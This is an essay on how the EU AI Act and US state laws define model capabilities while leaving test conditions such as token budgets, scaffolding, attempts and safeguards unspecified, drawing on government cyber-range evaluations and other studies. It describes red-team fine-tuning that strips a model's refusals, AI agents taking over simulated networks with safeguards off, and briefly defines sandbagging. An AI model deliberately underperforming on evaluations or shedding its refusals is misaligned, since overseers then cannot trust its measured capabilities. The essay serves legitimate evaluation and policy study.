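# How AI laws define model capabilities without fixing the test conditions

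## Capability, elicitation and where the law relies on them

Several AI laws impose duties based on what a model can do. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models (models that handle many kinds of task, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude) have extra duties once a model has "high-impact capabilities". In California, the largest developers must publish how they check whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. But what a model does in a test depends heavily on which tools the testers give it, how long they let it work and how often they let it try. Legislators have mostly left those choices open. A developer can therefore test a model honestly and still not know whether a legal term applies to it, and a regulator who runs the test differently may get a different answer.

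A 2026 case shows how much a measured capability can depend on the test conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model that the institute tested got through the network on less than 30 million tokens. Testers who made one attempt and stopped at 10 million would therefore have recorded a failure.

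Suppose a statute applies to any model "capable of" carrying out a cyberattack on its own. The same model might succeed under one set of test conditions and fail under another, and the word "capable" does not specify which result determines whether the statute applies.

### What can vary in a test

In ordinary speech "can" borrows its conditions from context. A pianist can play a sonata even when there is no piano in the room, and nobody finds this confusing. With AI models the context is rarely so obvious, so the conditions need stating. Capability, as used here, means what a model can do under some stated or assumed set of conditions. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do. The conditions that testers choose are the elicitation conditions, and there are at least seven of them:

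- the prompt, meaning the instructions, examples and hints that the model receives (AISI's testers explicitly directed Mythos Preview to attack);
- tools and scaffolding, where scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work in many steps;
- inference compute, the computing spent when a model runs, as distinct from the computing spent to train it, which testers usually cap by setting a token budget;
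- the number of attempts, and whether the model learns after each one if its answer was right;
- fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples and can add a skill or remove a habit of refusing;
- safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters on what goes in and comes out, which testers may leave on or switch off;
- the skill of the person using the model.

The effect of test conditions on scores varies by task, but *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found enough variation across seven benchmarks to call scores "protocol-dependent". Under-elicitation is testing that shows less than the model can do. Deliberate underperformance by the model or its developer is usually called sandbagging.

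A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts will probably succeed at least once if the user can try several times. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, independently of the others, at least one of five attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. A tool that writes tax returns doesn't work if it succeeds only 30 percent of the time, but that rate is enough for an attacker who can fail four times and try again.

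It is also unclear where a model ends. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) counts the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the source code as the model and everything beyond them as the system, but notes that nobody has settled the distinction. On this definition, a filter that blocks dangerous answers belongs to the system, while a refusal trained into the weights belongs to the model. A lawyer reading a statute about "models" might treat the two differently, even though a user who asks for help with an attack is refused either way. Scaffolding also blurs the line. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that an AI agent's capability lies in the scaffolding as much as in the model.

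### Three readings of "can"

On the released-model reading, "the model can do X" means that it does X as offered to users, with safeguards on. AISI's three successes do not settle whether it can, because the testers had told the model to attack and given it network access. If the version customers get refuses such requests, then the model cannot carry out the attacks in this sense, however large the budget. Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview, so most people could not use it, and on this reading it had no capabilities for them. This reading fits product law, which judges products as sold. However, it makes a model's legal status depend on safeguards that can fail or change from one week to the next.

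On the misuser reading, "the model can do X" means that a relevant bad actor could get X from it with their own skill and budget. The budget needed can be small. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and always less than $60, although those were narrower tasks on earlier models. McFadyen and colleagues say that results at high budgets apply to well-resourced actors and results at low budgets to everyone else. The attacker would also need a way past the safeguards and initial access to the target's network. AISI's simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once someone had gained access. A competent criminal could therefore probably use the model against a careless target,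 but whether they could use it against a well-defended one remains open.

On the best-effort reading, "the model can do X" means that the best known elicitation gets X from it. By this standard, Mythos Preview clearly can take over the network, and its success rate of three in ten is a lower bound, because its progress was still rising with budget at 100 million tokens. This reading has obvious appeal for a safety regulator, but the search for better elicitation has no natural stopping point, and the best known method changes over time. Better scaffolding published next spring could make a model "capable" in the legal sense even though its weights had not changed since its release.

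The misuser and best-effort readings differ less when a developer publishes the weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune the model, and Ansari notes that fine-tuning removes its built-in protections. A bad actor then needs only skill and computing power to reach the best known result.

### Coverage and assessment

The sensible reading of a capability term depends partly on its purpose. In some laws, the term determines whether the law, or its stricter part, applies to a model. In others, the developer is already covered and must assess the model for the capability the term describes.

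The AI Act is the main example of a law that determines coverage by capability. A model falls into the stricter category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) instead bases coverage on training computation and revenue, as shown in the enacted text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Capability matters later, when a large developer must describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk".

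Deciding whether a law covers a model requires comparable tests, because the answer is yes or no, has costs attached, and should be the same for two developers with equally able models. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5 percent at 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent at 50 million. If the legal threshold were 20 percent, a developer who stopped testing at 2 million tokens would stay outside the law, while a more careful competitor with an identical model would fall inside it. Common test conditions remove that penalty for careful testing. They matter even more where the legal term is comparative, as in the AI Act, because nobody can say that one model matches another without testing both in the same way. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets over a large shared range.

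A legal duty to assess a model's risks calls for thorough testing, because the most serious mistake is to miss a dangerous ability and release the model without the protections it needs. Testers should fit the prompts and tools to the model and keep raising the budget until the score stops climbing. It hardly matters whether a rival's model was tested the same way. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* of 2025 leans towards this approach. Companies that sign it recognise that risk assessment should cover, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs.

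It is hard for one test to produce comparable results and also elicit each model's full capabilities. McFadyen and colleagues prioritised comparability, applying the same three simple techniques to every model rather than tailoring the scaffolding to each benchmark. They describe the outcome as a lower bound on what elicitation can achieve, and warn that a comparable set-up does not guarantee full elicitation. This is a sensible way to rank models, but a developer who did nothing more would not have met a duty to find out the worst a model could do.

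### Training compute as a trigger

Legislators can decide which models a law covers without testing them by using training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A compute threshold is the amount above which a law applies or presumes a capability, usually 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in the United States. According to Heim and Koessler, one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. No developer would reach 10²⁶ by accident, because it would take some 530,000 chip-weeks, or about ten thousand A100s running at that rate for a year.

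Training compute is used as a measure because more of it tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, and lower error tends to go with greater capability. It is also practical, since a developer can estimate the total before training starts and calculate it before release. Companies that rent out computing can check the figure without learning trade secrets. Small firms are mostly exempt because compute is expensive. Counting compute also requires no elicitation, so there are no prompts to argue over or elicitation budget to set.

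California's legislators wrote much of this reasoning into SB 53. Each year the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, and must consider how early a developer can tell that it is covered, how simple the determination is and whether outsiders can verify it. A capability test would do badly on all three counts, because someone must first train the model, then choose the test conditions, and then persuade outsiders that those conditions were right. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also points out that a numerical threshold would clarify the scope of proposals that refer only to "systems with dangerous capabilities".

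Compute is only a proxy for capability, as defenders of compute thresholds admit. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". Proposals and laws also differ on which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because they say fine-tuning usually adds little computation and happens too often to keep measuring. Both the AI Act's recitals and SB 53 include fine-tuning. Yet Heim and Koessler also say that improvements made after the main run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, in 2024, he objected more broadly that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous as the large ones.

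Heim and Koessler also thought the measure fairly hard to game, since a developer who cuts training compute generally cuts capability too. Inference compute has weakened that argument. Ansari suggests that a capability which needs 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that uses repeated sampling and longer reasoning. The figures are illustrative, but the same effect appeared in The Last Ones, where more inference compute turned failure into success. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests adding a second, lower threshold for models whose later training lets them benefit from heavy inference compute. It also notes that an older model given 100,000 times its normal inference compute might not be able to use most of it. None of the threshold regimes that Ansari surveys counts inference compute.

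To address the imprecision, Heim and Koessler propose using compute as an initial filter and then capability evaluations to decide which protections a model needs. This approach seems right, and the American state laws roughly follow it. However, it leaves open the conditions under which those evaluations should be run, and a count of training operations does not help to settle them.

The table sets out the four main laws. The New York and Illinois entries draw on *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The California date comes from DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The choice of threshold makes a practical difference. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026 and around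 fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.

| Law | Trigger | Capability term | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations; regulators can also designate models below that | "High-impact capabilities" (decides coverage) | In force since August 2024; duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations; fuller duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | "Capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk" (sets an assessment duty) | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
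| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ training operations and developer revenue of $500 million | Catastrophic risk, covering much the same dangers as in California (assessment) | Signed December 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Catastrophic risk, covering much the same dangers as in California (assessment) | Approved in 2026 |

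## How much test conditions change a measured capability

In several published experiments, changing the test conditions moved the same model's score by 10 points or more, and in one the score went from zero to above the level of human experts. In others it hardly moved. The effect depends on the task and on what the testers changed. If it were always just a point or two, legislators could leave the conditions open without much harm.

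### Token budgets

AISI reports some of its results as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon of the most advanced models from roughly 2 hours to 14. A law covering any model that could do a full day of a hacker's work would exclude these models at the smaller budget and include them at the larger one.

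The token budget also affects how fast models seem to improve. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend line was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A regulator who used tests with small token budgets to forecast when models would cross a threshold would therefore predict too late a date.

Outside cybersecurity, the results are mixed. McFadyen and colleagues ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks, with ten runs per task. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the largest that testers usually allow.

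| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
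| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The software gains are small partly because the usual budgets are already generous. On HealthBench, a budget about 600 times larger made almost no difference. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit, and a model giving medical advice gets little such feedback. A law that fixed one token budget for every subject would waste money on some tests and still stop others too early.

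### Tools and scaffolding

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds on five models after registering the hypotheses. GAIA is a set of assistant tasks that involve web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. The simplest scaffold was a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Another split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater who checks progress, with the same model in every role. Each model had three attempts at each of 139 questions.

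Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56 percent on the harder questions with the simple loop and 84 percent with the three roles. Those figures exclude runs spoiled by a software fault. If those runs count as failures, the gap between Opus's best and worst scaffolds shrinks to 14 points. The gap for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only 6 points. The simple loop also had a different web tool and no text editor, so Starace cannot say how much of the difference came from the tools. This uncertainty hardly matters for a law that mentions neither tools nor scaffolding, because the tester chooses both.

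Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best result on the harder questions, 86 percent, using a scaffold that writes a plan first. Opus 4.7 scored either 2 or 30 percentage points lower, depending on its scaffold. An official applying a comparative test like the one in the AI Act could therefore defend saying either that Opus "matches" Gemini or that it doesn't.

Starace expected stronger models to depend less on scaffolding. On the harder questions, however, the strongest of the three Anthropic models gained the most from it. This is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to expect scaffolding to matter less as models improve.

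Coding scores seem to depend less on the test setup, at least with recent models. METR, a research group that measures how well AI agents work unaided, checked whether its general-purpose scaffolds were limiting models' performance by comparing them with Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models (METR 2026). When METR resampled its data, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's scaffold in 50.7 percent of samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in 14.5 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant, and giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its preliminary result. An older model had shown a much larger effect. Starace cites work by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 percent of a set of coding problems with light elicitation and 62 percent with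 heavy elicitation.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* also found that the same model's success differed by only 0 to 8 points between scaffolds. But some scaffolds used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others. So two testers who set the same token budget may still be testing under unequal conditions, because a wasteful scaffold will use up the budget sooner.

### Refusals and fine-tuning

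Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss model in August 2025, its researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure computing budget. They trained one version to stop refusing requests, then trained others further on biology tasks with a web browser and on hacking challenges.

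One of OpenAI's tests asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts score about 20 percent. The released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the biology version beat the experts. The zero is correct on the released-model reading, but on the best-effort reading it measures the model's willingness to answer and gives almost no information about its knowledge. OpenAI had good reason to care about the best-effort reading because anyone could download the weights.

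The same effort in cybersecurity raised scores on professional-level hacking challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues point out that the original model never refused those tasks, and that it mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. The biology version also stayed below expert level at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Switching off safeguards can completely change a result if they were blocking the answer, but it does not give the model a skill it lacks.

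### What the gains are worth in training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques that improve a model after training, such as tool use, better prompting, scaffolding and picking the best of several answers. They estimated that most of these techniques improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. The review included no new experiments and covered only techniques and models available by 2023.

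*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has since estimated that a developer who trains with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to make up for it. If that rate held for AISI's cyber tasks, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would have the same effect as using about 8.5 times as much training compute. A model trained with little more than a tenth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations could then perform like one at the threshold. However, MIRI also finds that performance levels off beyond a certain number of tokens, and that models with more training score higher at any given amount of inference compute.

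### A hacking result published with its conditions

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network to date. The network imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research and has much stronger security than The Last Ones. Its designers did not deliberately include a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026); an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth.

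AISI was unusually open about how it got this result. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) draws on the technical report to list the main test conditions, each of which changes what the result means.

AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result applies to someone who has already got past them. It doesn't show how hard that would be or, as AISI says, what a customer could get from the public version.

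The network had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to an attack in progress. The models found a path through a hardened network, but the evaluation did not test whether they could do so unnoticed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, and a security team might have caught it in that time. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* gives another reason why cyber evaluations should include active defenders. It argues that models may soon beat every passive range, which would make such ranges useless for measuring progress.

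The models also began with more access than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let them pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. So the runs don't show that the models could have broken into those computers. AISI had also turned off a set of Windows security features, including one that protects stored credentials, because they worked badly with the simulation.

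GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's cost $429. The misuser reading is much easier to apply at these prices, because almost any criminal who had got past the safeguards and into a company's network could afford such a run.

Zorz also reports that AISI thinks better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could improve the results. The finding therefore overstates the models' capabilities in some respects and understates them in others, and readers can judge this only because AISI published the test conditions.

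Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for handling severe risks, a model can reach the "Critical" level by being able to devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish "against hardened targets given only a high level desired goal". This definition rules out human help along the way, which many statutes do not, but it doesn't mention defenders, budgets or the number of attempts. Someone who thinks a target is "hardened" only if a security team is watching it could accept every number from Zero Energy and still deny that the models had met the definition.

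### Why a failed test proves less than a successful one

The best-effort reading defines a model's capability as the highest score it could get under any possible elicitation conditions. Testers try only a few of those conditions, so apart from luck and faulty scoring, their result can't exceed that maximum but may fall short of it. One success shows that the model can do the task under some conditions, while a failure might mean that it can't, or that the testers used the wrong prompt, a poor tool or too few tokens.

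Claude Mythos Preview failed on another AISI range, Cooling Tower, which tests attacks on operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the part that covers ordinary office computing, so AISI warned that the result did not necessarily show weakness at industrial attacks. Simple scoring errors can also hide ability. In METR's comparison, the scoring code at first rejected some correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks. METR found this only by reading transcripts where a scaffold had done unexpectedly badly.

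Even under the right conditions, a test can miss a capability by chance. A model that succeeds in 22 percent of independent attempts will still fail 12 times in a row about 5 percent of the time. Twelve straight failures therefore do not rule out a 22 percent success rate at the usual 95 percent confidence level, and that rate would be very useful to a patient attacker.

A safety rule can allow for the effect of test conditions by applying whenever the developer cannot rule out a capability, which is a lower bar than showing that the model has it. After preliminary tests of Astra, for example, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. This standard seems the right default for severe risks, but it needs to specify how much testing is enough, because no finite number of failed attempts can completely rule out a capability.

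### Conditions that overstate what users could do

If capability means what a model can do with best effort, tests mostly understate it. They can also overstate it if capability means what the released model can do or what a misuser could do with it, because testers may supply help that real users lack. In the simulated networks that Wallace and colleagues used, every model scored zero unless it received hints. A score with hints shows that a model can follow a plan once someone has supplied part of it, which is of little use to an attacker who has no plan.

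Telling a model whether its answer was right is a subtler kind of help. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it was not. A student with an unsolved problem has no answer key, but a hacker can often tell whether an exploit opened the system, so the same feedback may be realistic in cybersecurity and unrealistic in biology. Even without feedback, the main analysis gave credit for any correct answer in a run, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered success rates on most benchmarks.

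Allowing many attempts can mislead in the same way. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per task to solve 75 percent of the professional hacking challenges. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine might manage that many, but on a live network the failed attempts would probably expose the attacker.

The choice of tasks can also inflate a model's measured capability, because developers often train models on tasks that software can mark automatically, and testers prefer such tasks too. METR (2025) suggested this as one reason why Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a measured time horizon of about an hour even though AI tools slowed developers down in METR's randomised trial, which included many tasks of that length.

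## The EU definition of high-impact capabilities

Under the AI Act, every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU (a "provider") has some basic duties, such as adopting a copyright policy. If the model counts as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. A model falls into this stricter category mainly by having high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. The definition does not mention tools, token budget, number of attempts or safeguards. The articles on classification and the European Commission's guidance supply a few of these test conditions but leave most unspecified.

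### The wording of Article 3(64)

Article 3(64) does not supply the common test that "match or exceed" requires, so it cannot settle whether Claude Opus 4.7 matched Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in Starace's scaffold experiment. It also does not specify how close counts as a match, or how to treat a model that equals the leaders in mathematics but trails them in cybersecurity. Because "capabilities" is plural, a provider could argue that a model must match the leaders in every capability, while a regulator could argue that matching them in any important one is enough. Some researchers have proposed a benchmark formula to settle this.

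Because the definition says "recorded", it compares a model with the leading models' past results, which may differ from what those models can do. It does not specify who must have recorded the results. A developer's launch announcement, a government institute's test and a public leaderboard would all seem to qualify, though the testers may have used very different budgets and tools. If an outside laboratory retested the leading model with twenty times the usual budget and published a much higher score, the bar would, on a literal reading, rise for every other provider. A model that had matched the leader would no longer do so, even though neither model had changed.

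Capabilities that nobody has measured do not count towards the threshold, and some measured ones may not count either. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in the online version of *Recital 111*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Read strictly, this means that a laboratory's stronger unreleased model does not raise the threshold, even if the laboratory has published the model's scores.

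According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), "most advanced" does not refer to a fixed level of capability, so its meaning changes as the field does. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, call this a "moving target problem". An older model can lose its systemic-risk status when new ones are released, even though its risks and uses are the same as before, and when progress stalls it becomes unclear which models are the most advanced. The problem is smaller in practice because the Commission relies heavily on training compute, and the total compute used to train a model never falls. But nobody has decided how many models count as the most advanced, so it is unclear whether a model in tenth place would qualify.

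### Compute in place of a capability test

A model falls into the category if it meets either of two conditions in Article 51(1). Under point (a), as reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 51*, the model must have high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including indicators and benchmarks. This requires a technical basis for classification but leaves every elicitation condition to whoever decides what is "appropriate". *Recital 111* adds that the tools and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risk. A test with a tiny token budget is a poor predictor of what an agent can do with a large one, so the recital gives some support to thorough elicitation, though it does not set out a test protocol.

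The Commission can fill the gap with delegated acts, which are secondary legislation that changes or supplements the details of a law. Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" use them to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks, but only "when necessary".

In the meantime, the Act relies on Article 51(2), which presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission's guidelines specify precisely what to count. As a general rule, providers should include all the computing that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, the computing for all 100 counts. Providers do not count evaluations, or the computing that trained a larger "parent" model whose abilities a smaller model acquires through distillation, which means learning to imitate the parent's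 outputs. Although there is no comparable margin for capability scores, the Commission allows a 30 percent margin of error in the operation count, so a provider may report 9 × 10²⁴ operations in good faith when the true figure is 1.17 × 10²⁵.

The total excludes the compute that a finished model uses on users' tasks, as well as its tools and scaffolding. Inference compute counts only when the developer uses it to improve the model, for example by generating private training data. The presumption therefore does not require a choice of elicitation conditions, which makes it easy to apply, but it also does not account for anything that happens at run time.

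The Commission treats all versions that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, and it asks the provider to track total training compute throughout the model's life. A year of further training could therefore push a model over the compute threshold. As a rule of thumb, another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the new version only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. On Davidson and colleagues' figures, fine-tuning rarely uses close to that much. A company could therefore remove a model's refusals or train it to use hacking tools without becoming responsible for it under these rules.

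The Commission's practice also differs from the Act's text. Article 52(1) requires notification when a model meets the capability condition in Article 51(1)(a). Read literally, this means that a provider whose model has used only 5 × 10²⁴ operations but equals the most capable models would have to notify the Commission and comply. The Commission's FAQ, however, says it does not expect providers below 10²⁵ to do either unless it has designated their model. This seems the only workable approach for now, since a provider can count operations but cannot know whether its model "matches" others until someone fixes the test. The guidelines do not bind providers, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

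### Designation and Annex XIII

Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can decide to place a model in the category, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The model must have capabilities or an impact "equivalent" to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. The test is therefore still comparative, but the Commission must consider seven criteria listed in Holistic AI's *Annex XIII*. Most of these can be assessed without elicitation, including the number of parameters, the amount of training data and computing, and the number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high market impact.

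The criterion on benchmarks and evaluations comes closest to naming elicitation conditions. It covers the number of tasks the model can do "without additional training", its adaptability to new tasks, its "level of autonomy and scalability" and "the tools it has access to". Each item leaves a good deal open:

- "Without additional training" suggests counting tasks before any fine-tuning, but adaptability to learn new tasks may be impossible to measure without it.
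- The tools a model "has access to" could be those its provider supplies or any that a user could connect. The narrower meaning fits the released-model reading. The broader one fits the misuser reading.
- "Scalability" might cover gains from more inference compute, or merely the ability to run many copies at once. The Annex does not define it.
- "Autonomy" implies that the Commission should look at what a model does over many unaided steps, but the Annex sets no length of task or token budget.

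The list is still useful because it lets the Commission consider evidence that a count of training operations misses. The Commission has said that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" when it designates a model, though it calls its thinking on AI agents preliminary. The Commission can also update the criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act, so it could define scalability or set a budget without asking legislators to reopen the Act.

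### Notification and rebuttal

The European Commission's *Article 52*, in the consolidated text of July 2026, gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. Companies plan their computing in advance, so a provider may learn this before training starts. Nobody needs to test the model at this stage, but under the guidelines the provider should estimate the total training compute to two significant figures and explain how it reached the estimate.

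Capability evidence becomes relevant if the provider contests the classification. Article 52(2) lets it argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of the model's specific characteristics. The Commission allows the provider to argue either that the model lacks high-impact capabilities or that it has them but poses no systemic risk. In the first case, the provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The stricter duties apply while the Commission decides.

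A provider that denies its model has high-impact capabilities should submit what it knows about the model's achieved or expected capabilities, including benchmark results. If the model is unfinished, the provider can submit forecasts, for example from scaling analyses, which extrapolate from smaller models or earlier stages of training. A forecast reflects the conditions of the tests it is based on. If those tests used no tools, the forecast describes the model without tools, even if the provider plans to sell it with them.

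The Commission also "strongly" advises providers to submit anything else that bears on capability. Its examples include the model's architecture, training data and techniques, "expected tool use" and "expected context length" (the amount of text a model can handle at once). This is the closest the guidelines come to a request for elicitation conditions, but the examples do not include inference compute, the number of attempts, prompts or scaffolding. Context length is a poor substitute for a token budget, because an agent that keeps notes can work through far more text than fits in its context. A provider could supply every item listed, and the Commission still might not be able to tell whether a score came from one quick attempt or a hundred long ones.

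The Commission does not accept existing or planned mitigations as a reason to exclude a model that has high-impact capabilities, a position it repeats in its frequently asked questions. A provider therefore cannot use the released-model reading to escape the category. Low scores caused by refusals, such as the near-zero biology score of OpenAI's gpt-oss, should not exclude a model either, although the guidelines do not directly address refusals in benchmark results. Otherwise a provider could use the same safeguards to lower a model's scores and then report those scores as its capability.

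If the Commission accepts the arguments, the provider must notify it again when there is a "substantial change" in the facts behind the decision. New tools that the provider adds could easily qualify, particularly if it had described its expected tool use. It is less clear whether better scaffolding published by an outside programmer would qualify, because the model and the provider's plans have not changed. The Commission can set conditions for reassessment in its decision, and these could require new tests after a set period or whenever elicitation improves markedly.

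If the Commission designated a model under Annex XIII, its provider can request reassessment only six months or more after the designation and must give new, objective reasons. A newer generation of leading models might be such a reason, since the designated model may no longer be equivalent to them.

### Whether high-impact capabilities are enough

Lawyers also disagree about whether high-impact capabilities alone are enough to put a model in the category. Under Article 51(1) they appear to be, because a model is classified if it meets "any of the following conditions", and having those capabilities is one of them.

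Hacker and colleagues argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for systemic risk. They rely on Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk separately. Under that definition, the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market through the model's reach or its harmful effects, and be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model. If capabilities alone were enough, they argue, the Act would label any leading model systemically risky, even if near-perfect guardrails meant it posed no such risk.

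The opposing reading has more support in the text. According to Recital 111, a model should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities. In the guidelines, the Commission applies the duties from the moment a model meets either condition in Article 51(1). The guardrail example is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's refusal to count mitigations. Capability isn't always decisive, since Article 52(2) lets a provider prove that a highly capable model poses no systemic risk. But the provider has to prove that this exception applies, and the duties remain in force in the meantime. If Hacker and colleagues are right, the absence of systemic risk would instead keep a model out of the category from the start.

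Their reading would also make testing harder. They think a risk is "specific" to the most advanced models if it is significantly greater in them than in less advanced ones. For cyberattacks, for example, a regulator would have to estimate how much more a criminal could do with one of the most advanced models than with a less advanced one. It would need to test both with the same tools and budget, and the Act does not set those conditions either.

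### Two borderline models

Suppose a company trains a model with just under 10²⁵ operations, while the leading companies have used about 10²⁶. The model scores far below theirs with an ordinary token budget, but matches their published scores when it can use 25 times as many tokens. MIRI's estimate implies that roughly this increase would offset a tenfold gap in training compute.

The presumption does not apply, and the Commission does not expect a notification. Yet on a literal reading of Article 3(64), the model has high-impact capabilities, because it matches the results testers have recorded for the leading models. Those models would probably also do better with 25 times as many tokens, so this one still falls short at equal token budgets. Equal budgets are the fairer basis for deciding coverage, since otherwise a model could qualify just because earlier testers had given the leading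 models too few tokens. The model can still do harm, because a criminal who can pay for the longer runs gets the same result from it as from a leading model on a smaller budget.

The Commission could designate the model, citing its autonomy, access to tools and perhaps scalability. The stricter duties would start when the Commission informed the provider. But someone would first have to discover what the model can do, and without a notification the Commission might have no reason to pay for long test runs. The model would probably stay out of the category until an outside tester published a surprising result.

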